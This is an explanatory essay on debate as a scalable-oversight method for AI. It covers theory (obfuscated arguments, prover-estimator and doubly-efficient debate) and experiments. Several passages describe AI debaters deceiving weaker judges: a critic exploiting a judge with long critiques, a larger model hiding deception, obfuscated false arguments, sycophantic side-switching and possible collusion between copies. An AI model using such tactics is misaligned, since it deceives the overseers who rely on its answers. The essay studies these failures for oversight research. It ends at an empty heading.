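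One author replied that they were also "pretty unsure" whether honesty would win and wanted to see experiments with better debaters. But they thought honesty had a better chance in recursive debate, where each round examines one part of the previous claim, than in the debates people usually have. A human debater can bury a manipulative argument among many other claims, whereas a single inconsistency or manipulative move can lose a recursive debate. In reply to another comment, the same side argued that judges should do better with debate than without it because they see criticisms that they can evaluate but could not have found themselves, and because they have to rule on only one small subclaim.

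This is a good reply to manipulation by volume, but it is weaker against inconsistency. Buhl and colleagues themselves describe a debater that uses the same term with different meanings in different subclaims, which a judge who sees only one subclaim will not notice. Cross-examination would expose the change of meaning, but the protocol they sketch does not include it. They hope future protocols can combine the two.

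Irving and colleagues (2018) suggest keeping statements short, because they think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to take control of a person's judgment. Manipulation would then need several statements, and the opponent could win by pointing it out. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion at different points in the debate. If the judge still swings towards whoever spoke last at the end, the debate isn't working. This check would detect the most obvious kind of tug-of-war, but it would miss a judge who settles firmly on a false answer.

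The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, and the two-by-two game supports this. If p is 0.6 and a careless judge reverses one verdict in five at random, p becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The reward for honesty is smaller, but honesty is still the better choice. A systematic error, such as always preferring the answer that fits the judge's existing beliefs, can push p below 1/2 on the questions it affects, and more training would then make lying on those questions more common.

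Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their argument. They limit the system to AI research questions that don't involve value judgments, and suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

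Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 proposal, covers the judge's errors with a separate assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He models the human as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. M is the full computation that debate is meant to shorten, with every branch explored and the human consulted at the ends. The assumption is that M(H), the result of running this computation with this human, is safe. In a related comment, Irving divides the safety of debate into whether the full computation is safe, even with small changes, and whether training for debate produces something close to it. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe regardless of how training goes.

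An honest opponent is then no help, as in bhauth's perpetual-motion example.

In the discussion of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, Irving suggested a way to limit the damage. Suppose the judge knows only Newtonian physics, and the debaters know a better theory that they cannot explain to the judge. A debater might still show that a question falls outside the range in which anyone has tested Newton's laws. The judge could then accept that the question is unresolved and avoid endorsing a false answer. Irving conceded that this limits capability, since people could not use the better theory even though the AI systems knew it. He thought that might be acceptable unless success required perfect answers, for example because several AI systems were competing and the better theory gave one of them an advantage it needed.

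## Whether one model on both sides gives equal strength

Bob caught Alice's extra prime because he could count as well as she could. Irving and colleagues concede that if Bob were weaker than Alice, she could get away with lies he couldn't expose. They propose using the same weights for both debaters to keep them equally strong. Alice and Bob would then be one network with different instructions, so Bob would know everything Alice knows about prime numbers and about persuading people.

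The two sides also stay equally strong as the network improves. In the debates run for *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable debaters did no better than less capable ones, as one would expect if every gain also strengthens the opponent. More capable judges, however, reached better verdicts.

Giving both debaters the same weights guarantees only that they have the same knowledge and skill. A debater's chances of winning also depend on what it can see, when it speaks, its role and which answer it defends.

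### Showing each debater the other's reasoning

Two copies of a network still work out their statements separately. Irving and colleagues compare this to chess and Go, where both players see the whole board but not each other's thoughts. Each player would benefit from knowing the other's thoughts, since neither can calculate everything.

*AI safety via debate* suggests giving each debater the other's activations from earlier turns. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. If Alice claimed that 9 is prime, Bob would receive her claim along with the activations that produced it. If she had worked out that 9 is 3 × 3 before lying, he could probably tell.

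Training normally improves a network by tracing a result back through every number that contributed to it. If it traced Bob's moves back into Alice's activations, she could learn to produce activations that make him play badly. Irving and colleagues would therefore treat the shared activations as fixed during training.

They expect sharing to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob would know that Alice was lying, but he would still have to show the judge. Sharing would do little about honest mistakes, because a debater that believes a false answer has no hidden knowledge of the truth to pass on. It might also make it easier for two copies to collude, a risk that depends on what training rewards. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, each debater instead reasons before it speaks, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

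### Who speaks last

Turn order can decide a close debate between identical debaters. Irving and colleagues measured this with a simple image game. Two programs see a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, does not. One program defends the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels to the judge. Both choose their moves with the same search method, so neither is more skilful. The honest side won this often:

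| Pixels revealed | Must the liar name its digit in advance? | Honest side moves first | Honest side moves second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |

The honest side gained 14 to 17 percentage points by moving second when the liar could adapt its story, but only about 3 when the liar had to commit at the start. So the rule against changing answers also makes speaking order matter less.

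Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found a similar effect among language models. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of six pairings of models, with 290 debates in each pairing.

An order effect shows up in the win rates, so designers can measure it and correct for it. Irving and colleagues list three remedies:

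- The debaters speak simultaneously, each seeing only the earlier rounds. This makes the game symmetrical but perhaps noisier or harder to learn.
- They debate every question twice and exchange places, which doubles what the judge has to read.
- The judge adds points to the disadvantaged side's score, as Go does for the player who moves second. It is unclear how to get scores that fine from people.

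### Proposers and critics

Many versions of debate give the two sides different jobs, so using the same model for both can still produce very unequal results. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, a single model both solved mathematics problems and criticised the solutions, and the critic won on almost every problem. It won because its critiques had grown much longer and the judge tended to believe long critiques, not because it had become better at mathematics than the solver.

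Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, a critic will by default exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. But a critic limited to 150 words may not be able to explain a subtle error.

The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has to argue for a falsehood when the solution is correct. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, whichever instructions it had.

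Debating twice with the roles swapped would be fair to the two copies, but it wouldn't help the judge. If the critic always wins, for example, true answers lose as often as false ones. Debate works only if the true answer has an advantage, and giving both copies an equal chance of winning doesn't guarantee that.

Kenton and colleagues also suspect that sharing weights slows learning, because training for one job may interfere with training for the other. Separate networks would avoid this but take twice the memory, and one could become stronger than the other.

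### What the model believes

Two copies of a model also have the same beliefs, so when they defend opposite answers, at least one is arguing for an answer it does not believe. Carro and colleagues tested whether this matters using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which were current in 2025.

They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One asks whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model each question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any question on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

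Every pair of models debated every question, with three turns of about 200 words for each side. In the simultaneous debates, each model defended both positions. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. Carro and colleagues used the results to rate the models' persuasiveness with Elo, the rating system used in chess. They gave each model separate ratings for arguing in line with its belief and against it.

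All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. In debates where the speakers took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both defended their beliefs, but it fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against them. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

If the effect is real, it gives an advantage to the copy defending the answer the model believes. This raises p, the chance that a true answer beats a false one, when the belief is true, and lowers p when it is false. Debate between copies would then help the judge least on questions the model gets wrong, which is where the judge most needs help.

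But the result may be due more to the judge than to the debaters. In the simultaneous debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, largely regardless of which debater defended it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial role in its verdicts. The debaters and the judge are all commercial assistants, and they probably agree on many moral questions. A model defending its own belief would often be defending the judge's belief too, and would win more often even if it argued no better.

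In another of their comparisons, GPT-5 rated pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. It tended to rate the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. So the experiment is stronger evidence that the judge preferred certain sides than that believing a side makes a model argue it better.

A model that can choose its side may not choose the one it believes. Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's belief, such as a vengeful person inclined towards vigilante justice, and asked the model which side it would like to defend. The models often switched to the side that the judge would presumably like, but they rarely switched without the description. The experiment doesn't show whether switching helps a model win, because the researchers told the real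 judge to be objective instead of giving it the character they had described.

### When one debater is stronger

The same experiment also had different models debate each other. In simultaneous debates, o3 won 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, defending both sides of every question. Excluding ties, such as when the same position won whoever defended it, the stronger debater usually won. All four debaters were more capable than the judge, but that did not protect the weaker debater on questions where nobody could check the answer.

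In a small hackathon project, Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes tested a much larger mismatch, with a model of 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) assigned to deceive and an honest opponent of 8 billion. The judge missed more deception after a debate than a small model did when it inspected the work alone. The researchers conclude that debate can help a deceiver when the gap in capability is large.

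The evidence for this is thin. The tables cover 73 cases, and the debaters exchanged only text and could not test their claims by running anything. The small model was also bad at the task on its own. It raised the alarm in 71% of the deceptive cases and 72% of the innocent ones, so its alarms carried no information. After a debate the figures were 41% and 36%, so the judge could still barely tell the two kinds of case apart.

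The honest debater, like the judge, had 8 billion parameters. It was far weaker than the liar and had no obvious advantage over the judge. The project cannot show which of these weaknesses mattered.

### Equality with the liar or a margin over the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to separate these two explanations because it keeps the debaters equal and varies how the judge compares with them. One model plays both debaters. As proposer, it solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and as critic, it says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution and there is no critic.

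They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater, in both roles | Judge | Problems each solves alone (debater / judge) | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge checks for itself (consultancy / debate) |
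|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +7 to +14 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +16 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | no clear change | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | no clear change | 67% / 53% |

The debaters were equally strong in all five pairings, but debate helped in only three, so equal strength does not guarantee that debate helps. Being stronger than the judge overall does not guarantee it either. The larger Qwen debater and the larger gpt-oss debater each had a solve rate about nine percentage points higher than their judge's, but debate helped only in the Qwen pairing.

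The critic's advantage over the judge in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones did predict the results. Where debate helped, the critic was clearly better at this than a judge that saw only the solution. In the other two pairings, the critic was slightly worse or less than one point better, so the judge had little or nothing to gain by listening to it.

The judge also has to check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge checked solutions for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% when a critic took part. It summarised the disagreement instead of testing who was right. Where debate helped, judges kept checking, their scores came within three points of the critic's, and they approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

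These gains don't seem to come just from having more text to read. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with another proposer who defended its own solution did not close the gap. But the experiment had only five pairings, and neither condition was met in the two where debate did not help, so it cannot show whether either one alone would have been enough.

The debaters also weren't trying to lie. The critic was free to agree, both sides could win, and Elasky and colleagues did not train the models on the verdicts. In a reply to a comment on their companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, they accepted that their format is not adversarial. This probably explains why letting the debaters answer each other made no measurable difference. A proposer that has made an honest mistake may have no clever reply to a good criticism, whereas a skilled liar might have one.

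Kenton and colleagues, whose debaters did compete for reward, found a similar limit on what a critic's advantage can achieve. Their critic learned to classify solutions accurately when it was given the correct answers during training. When it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were noisy. The kind of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that people benefited from debates about scientific discoveries, especially when they had been unsure, while weaker language models mostly did not.

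The Elo scale gives a simple way to combine the liar's strength with the judge's ability to recognise the truth. Let D be the liar's lead over the honest debater in rating points, and let T be the number of points that defending the true answer is worth before a particular judge. If the two simply add up, the honest debater wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − T)/400))

The honest side's chance of winning is above 1/2 exactly when T, the advantage of arguing for the truth, is greater than D, the deceiver's advantage in skill. Between equal debaters D is zero, so any advantage for the truth is enough. In the simultaneous debates, o3's rating was 199 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Gemini would be the favourite when telling the truth against o3 only if the truth added more than 199 points to its rating. With an advantage that large, the honest side would win at least 76% of debates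 between equal debaters.

So debate can work when the honest debater is weaker than the liar, provided that the advantage of arguing for the truth, T, exceeds the liar's lead. Truth gives an advantage only if the honest debater can see a flaw that the judge would have missed and the judge can confirm it. In the prime game, this advantage is so large that Bob would beat Alice with basic arithmetic even if she were the best mathematician in the world, because the judge can confirm that 9 is 3 × 3. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic offered the judge almost nothing, so T was close to zero and equal strength could not make up for it.

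A margin over the judge is therefore a more basic requirement than equality with the liar, which reduces how large that margin has to be. But T is not fixed, because the liar can choose which lie to tell. A liar much stronger than its opponent can choose one whose flaw the opponent won't find, even if the opponent is much stronger than the judge. Using one model for both sides guards against this only if finding a flaw is about as easy as hiding it. Li and colleagues describe dishonest arguments that a debater can produce efficiently but its opponent cannot refute efficiently. Two copies of a model with equal computing power would not be evenly matched when one of them uses such an argument. Holland and colleagues report that a later protocol lets the honest side win with computing resources comparable to the liar's, provided that the argument meets certain stability assumptions.

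## How much computation the honest side needs

When Alice lies in the prime-counting game, Bob can always work out which half of the range she has miscounted. In some other arguments, Bob is as capable as Alice and knows that her argument is flawed, but still can't find the mistake. Theorists have therefore replaced the vague requirement of equal strength with a calculation of how much computation an honest debater needs, depending on the argument and how powerful the opponent is.

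### A mistake neither debater can find

Suppose the question is whether a particular 617-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes that nobody can feasibly find. Some encryption relies on such numbers. Both debaters know the number is not prime, because a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test shows this without revealing the factors.

Alice says it is prime anyway. A number that isn't prime has a factor, other than 1, no larger than its square root. So she splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob would have to find the factor to know which, so he can only guess. If he guesses wrong, everything Alice then says about that half is true, and she wins. If he guesses right, she splits that half again, so he needs about a thousand correct guesses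 in a row to win.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses primality testing to illustrate an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate with feasible computation. Equal strength doesn't help Bob, because Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so he could read all her activations and learn nothing useful. The chance p that an honest Bob beats her is close to zero, even if they are the same model.

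A judge could learn to distrust this trick, because factoring is known to be hard and Bob's failure to find a factor therefore shows little. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a more troubling difficulty in debates they ran at OpenAI, in which people argued about physics questions before judges who knew less physics. By 2020 the researchers had changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or switching definitions, but they had found no fix for long arguments with one well-hidden mistake. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

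They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think is about 50% likely, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but nobody knows which. She can defend each claim the same way, using another statement that is about 50% likely. After ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims, one of which is false. Someone who checked 50 of them at random would find nothing wrong 95% of the time.

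True arguments can also be long, and a dishonest Bob can claim that any of them must contain a mistake somewhere. Obfuscated arguments win if the rules require him to find the mistake, but long true arguments lose if his doubt is enough. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for the debaters to find any single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless many of its steps were wrong. Later theorems cover both kinds of argument.

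### Writing the whole argument out

The PSPACE theorem gives both debaters unlimited computation. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked for something harder, which they call doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater has a limited running time and must win against opponents with no limit at all. If Alice defends "yes" and Bob defends "no", the requirement is:

- if the true answer is yes, honest Alice gets the judge to say yes with probability at least c, against every possible Bob;
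- if the true answer is no, honest Bob keeps that probability down to at most s, against every possible Alice.

Here c is above 1/2 and s is below it. When human judgment involves no randomness, their protocol achieves c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. It works like this:

1. Both debaters have a set of instructions for answering the question. Some steps call for human judgment.
2. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
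3. Bob goes through her work and either accepts it or points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
4. The judge checks only that step, taking the earlier results it uses as given.

If the instructions take N steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to about N log N. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with N.

A larger opponent gains nothing because the instructions allow only one correct result at each step. Even if Alice has a million times Bob's computing power, a wrong final answer means she departed from the correct result at some first step, and Bob finds that step by redoing her work. She also can't hide the factor of the 617-digit number, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor up to the square root, which would take more than 10^308 lines.

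Human judgment is rarely all-or-nothing, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and her instructions are to exclude any study with a clear flaw in its methods. She leaves one out and says that a person would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

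When human judgments are probabilistic, many tiny errors can add up to a wrong conclusion. The second theorem therefore depends on a number K. If the probability of each human judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than about Kδ. The honest debater then needs about K²N log N time, and the judge needs about K² human judgments. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. K can be as large as N, and once it reaches about √N the protocol saves no human effort.

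Even a constant number of judgments can be too large to be practical. In the published protocol, the judge samples a disputed human judgment 192 × (150K)² × log 100 times, which is about 20 million when K is 1. This figure is not a forecast, because proofs often use larger constants than they need, and a version that the team checked with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, uses different ones.

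The theorem also requires a complete written argument that people could check if they had the time. For a large piece of software, this means documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If the question is open-ended, Alice first supplies a solution and its justification. The limit on the honest side's running time applies only from that point, so it doesn't include the work of finding the solution.

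The honest debater must be able to predict what people would say about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do. They also leave open what happens if those people are wrong about some steps.

For problems that meet these conditions, though, the theorem means that the honest debater doesn't have to be as strong as the deceiver. Honest Bob only has to be strong enough to follow the argument, however much stronger Alice is. The drawback is that this version of debate can't settle questions whose full justification is too long to write out.

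In some cases the protocol doesn't need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) has a single AI system prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this works when the computation gives the same result even if a small fraction of the human answers are corrupted, or when human judgment has a certain algebraic structure. It is hard to imagine real people's judgment having that structure, but the tolerance for corrupted answers is close to the robustness that Barnes and Christiano had in mind.

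### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short by developing only one branch of it, as the 2018 game does, but Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. They play as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims.
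3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely each combination of them is.
4. These new estimates imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the one Bob gave before, Alice earns the difference if she called its direction correctly and loses it if she called it wrongly.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the last one, and Bob's estimate is compared with that verdict.

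Alice also gets a small starting reward when Bob's first estimate matches her answer. Bob loses whatever she earns. The stakes grow by a fixed factor with each stage.

A small made-up example shows why obfuscation stops being a good strategy. A claim depends on ten steps that must all be true, and a person can check any one of them. The starting reward is 0.01, the comparison in step 4 is worth up to 0.1, and the comparison with the human verdict is worth up to 1.

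Suppose the claim is false because one of the ten steps is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives the claim 0% and each step 90%. These estimates are consistent because he is certain that exactly one step is false. Alice, who has said the claim is true, picks a step and calls 90% too low. She earns 0.1 if the step is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Calling the estimate too high also averages zero. In the old game, where Bob had to pick the false step, she would have won nine debates in ten.

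| The claim | What the debaters do | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| False, with one hidden flaw | Alice says true. Bob gives the claim 0% and each step 90% | 0 |
| False, with one hidden flaw | Alice says false. Bob gives the claim 0% | 0.01 |
| True | Alice says true. Bob gives the claim and every step 100% | 0.01 |
| True | Alice says true. Bob gives the claim 0% and each step 90%, as if there were a hidden flaw | 0.1 |

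Alice therefore does better by admitting that the false claim is false. Bob does worse if he casts vague doubt on a true claim, because every step Alice picks turns out to be true and he loses 0.1 each time. A judge who saw a single debate could not reliably tell the first row from the last, because the debaters say the same things in both and the person usually confirms the step. The difference appears only in the average reward over many debates, which training responds to.

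### Stable arguments

The factor by which the stakes grow depends on how easily small doubts about the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors are combined,

Pr[the conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρ × ε

at every point the debate might reach. Ten steps that must all be true have a ρ of 10, because ten separate 10% risks can add up to a certainty that one of them fails. This is how the dishonest Bob in the last row hides one enormous error among ten modest ones. Raising the stakes tenfold compensates for it.

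Other arguments are much less delicate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of whether most of the literature supports a drug. If 60 of 90 studies are favourable, a critic would have to discredit 15 of the 60 to remove the majority. Each favourable study would need, on average, a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4 even though the argument has 90 parts. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an earlier version's definition of stability and an error in its main theorem.

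The corrected theorem makes two promises about a debate in which Alice splits claims d times, into q subclaims each time.

- **Completeness.** If Alice can find a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against a Bob of any size.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η.

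In the ten-step case, d is 1 and ρ is 10, which gives the 0.01 in the table. If Alice meets the conditions of the completeness promise only on most questions, the promise covers only most questions. The soundness promise doesn't require stability. If Alice has only a delicate argument, she loses on average even when it is correct, so the protocol gives up some true answers to avoid endorsing false ones.

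This condition excludes mathematical proofs, because a proof can fail at any line. The paper suggests that future protocols might have a computer check the mathematical subclaims and leave the rest to debate. The condition also excludes cases where Alice knows the answer only as a hunch, because she has to know the answers to the subclaims too.

### More computation for Bob

The two promises treat the debaters differently. Honest Alice needs no advantage in computation and can face a Bob of any size. Honest Bob may need more computation than the Alice he faces. His strategy is a circuit with a number of gates proportional to at most

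q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question. At each gate he can call on Alice's own strategy, so he can draw on anything she is able to work out. If q is fixed and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n, this is polynomially more than Alice uses. The theorem therefore doesn't rest on exact equality. It asks for a Bob with Alice's abilities and considerably more time.

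Two copies of one model fit this fairly well, because a developer can let Bob's copy run for longer. But "polynomially more" can be a lot. With three subclaims at each split, q × 2^(3q) is 1,536. With ten it is about 11 billion. With the 90 studies in the drug example it exceeds 10^80, and the guarantee is no longer useful, even though the argument is very stable. The margin η further increases the computation needed. If ρ is 4 and Alice splits twice, an honest Alice earns 1/64. For honesty to earn more than being wrong on one question in ten, η must be below a tenth of that, which makes 1/η² more than 400,000.

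The formula is an upper limit on the computation some good Bob needs, so a real one might need far less. But the theorem does not show that a second copy of the model, thinking for as long as the first, is enough.

### Checking at random

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol relieves Bob of nearly all this work. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether the argument's sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit. If it is, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge it.

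In the drug example, Bob can pick one of the 60 supposedly favourable studies at random, without knowing anything about them. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 15 of the 60 must be misdescribed, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. Over d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice does and however powerful she is. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses once.

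The number of repetitions depends heavily on the kind of argument. With three levels of subclaims, the protocol's guarantee works out as follows:

| How the subclaims support the claim | ρ | Smallest chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the sources agree, and more than half must | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| All ten steps must be true | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
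| 50 of 99 sources agree, and more than half must | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |

The prime-counting game is an example of a very delicate argument. Each split requires both half-counts to be right, so ρ is 2, but for the numbers up to 2^100 there are a hundred splits. If Bob picked halves at random, he would catch Alice in about one of every 10^30 debates, which is no more practical than testing every number. So in this game, Bob does have to know how to count the primes.

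For stable arguments, the result addresses the critics' demand for equal strength more directly than prover-estimator debate does. Honest Bob must understand how Alice's argument fits together, but he can be far weaker than she is in every other way. Li and colleagues also show that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Their guarantee holds for each question separately, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. The honest side's main burden moves to Alice, who must find a stable argument for a true answer and be able to solve every subclaim in it.

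The guarantee assumes that the person at the end is perfectly reliable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the person wrongly rules against Alice in 2% of checks. Over 191 debates, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one. The judge would instead have to compare how often Alice loses, which would be about 2% of debates if she is honest and possibly as little as 3.5% if she is lying. Telling those rates apart would take many more debates.

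Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. To be right at least 95% of the time, the checker must consult human judgment at least 0.9 × ρ^d times (58 in the first row of the table), even if Bob is honest and can see Alice's whole argument. This minimum includes Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so it applies to the honest side's work as well as the judge's.

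The proof assumes that Bob can learn about human judgment only by querying it as a black box, and that the simple questions at the ends of the argument are all different. If Bob had another way to spot Alice's mistakes, he could beat the limit. Li and colleagues wonder whether his ability to solve the same problems as Alice could provide one. Equal strength may therefore still help with delicate arguments, but nobody has shown how to get a guarantee from it when Alice can obfuscate.

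The judge's work is separate from the debaters' work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge only needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. But they assume that the debaters have unlimited computation. In their circuit protocol, the judge does very little, but one debater still computes every gate and the other has to check them to find one that is wrong. They list limits on the debaters' computation as an open problem.

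### Finding the strategy by training

These theorems prove that an honest strategy exists and bound the computation needed to run it, but none proves that training will find it. The gap between existence and training is widest for Bob in prover-estimator debate. The proof constructs his strategy by starting with uninformed guesses and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which take exponential computation to obtain. The resulting strategy is small enough to run, but constructing it this way is infeasible.

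In the protocol by Li and colleagues, a developer could program Bob instead of training him, since he only needs to measure sensitivity and pick at random. Alice would still need training, and her incentive to be honest may be slight. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a liar might lose only one debate in 64. Switching to honesty would then raise her chance of winning by less than two percentage points, which may be too small a gain to affect training.

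*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a test for whether training has worked. Developers could check Alice's average reward, which is known for honest answers supported by stable arguments and should be lower if she often answers wrongly. But wrong answers earn less only if Bob has learned to play well. Suppose he gives everything 100% in the earlier example of the ten-step claim with the hidden flaw. Alice can call the false claim true, accept all his estimates and earn 0.01, the same as she would for honestly defending a true claim. If she says his estimate for a randomly chosen step is too high, she earns another 0.1 on average.

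Other researchers study the learning directly. Li and colleagues mention 2023 work on algorithms for finding the equilibrium of a debate game with exponentially many strategies, and Lechner and colleagues develop a theory of learnability. The safety argument by Buhl and colleagues, which builds on prover-estimator debate, also requires evidence from outside the theorem to support its claim about training.

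## Experiments that assign one side the true answer

An experiment needs an actual debater to play the honest strategy, while a theorem can describe that strategy without anyone playing it. Most researchers supply the honest debater themselves rather than relying on the game to produce one. They take a question whose answer they know, tell one debater to defend that answer and the other to defend a false one, and count how often the judge picks the true side.

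Assigning one side the true answer and the other a false one gives the judge a lie to catch. Without this, Irving and colleagues expect two well-trained debaters to both tell the truth, and human debaters may be honest out of habit, whatever the game rewards. In one game from their 2018 paper, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal a single pixel. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing sides at random, so that one player has to lie.

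They played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult. Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to claim that the animal is a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing explanations until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice then reveals.

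### One liar or any liar

Irving and colleagues reason that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. This holds if "any liar" includes the best one, but an experiment tests only the liars that the researchers manage to produce.

Let W(h, l) be the chance that an honest debater using strategy h beats a liar using strategy l. For fully trained debaters, the number that matters is

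max_h min_l W(h, l)

which is how often the best honest strategy wins against the liar that troubles it most. An experiment measures W for one honest debater and one liar. Here is an example with made-up numbers for the honest side's chance of winning:

| | Half-hearted liar | Determined liar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest debater | 75% | 40% |
| Better honest debater | 90% | 60% |

A researcher who has only the ordinary honest debater and the half-hearted liar will see honesty win 75% of the time. A determined liar would lower that to 40%, and a better honest debater would then raise it to 60%, the relevant figure here. The measured 75% could have been too high or too low, because improving either debater changes the result.

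When one answer is true and the other false, the judge's accuracy equals the share of debates that the true side wins. The accuracy figures from these experiments therefore estimate p, the refutation probability, for particular debaters, judges and questions. If p exceeds 1/2, arguing for the true answer is rewarded more often than arguing for the false one. But the debaters are assigned their sides, so the result can't show that a debater free to choose would pick the true one. Such a debater might not know which answer is true. If it did, it could choose when to lie and which lie to tell, whereas researchers make both choices in most of these experiments.

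### Handwritten digits

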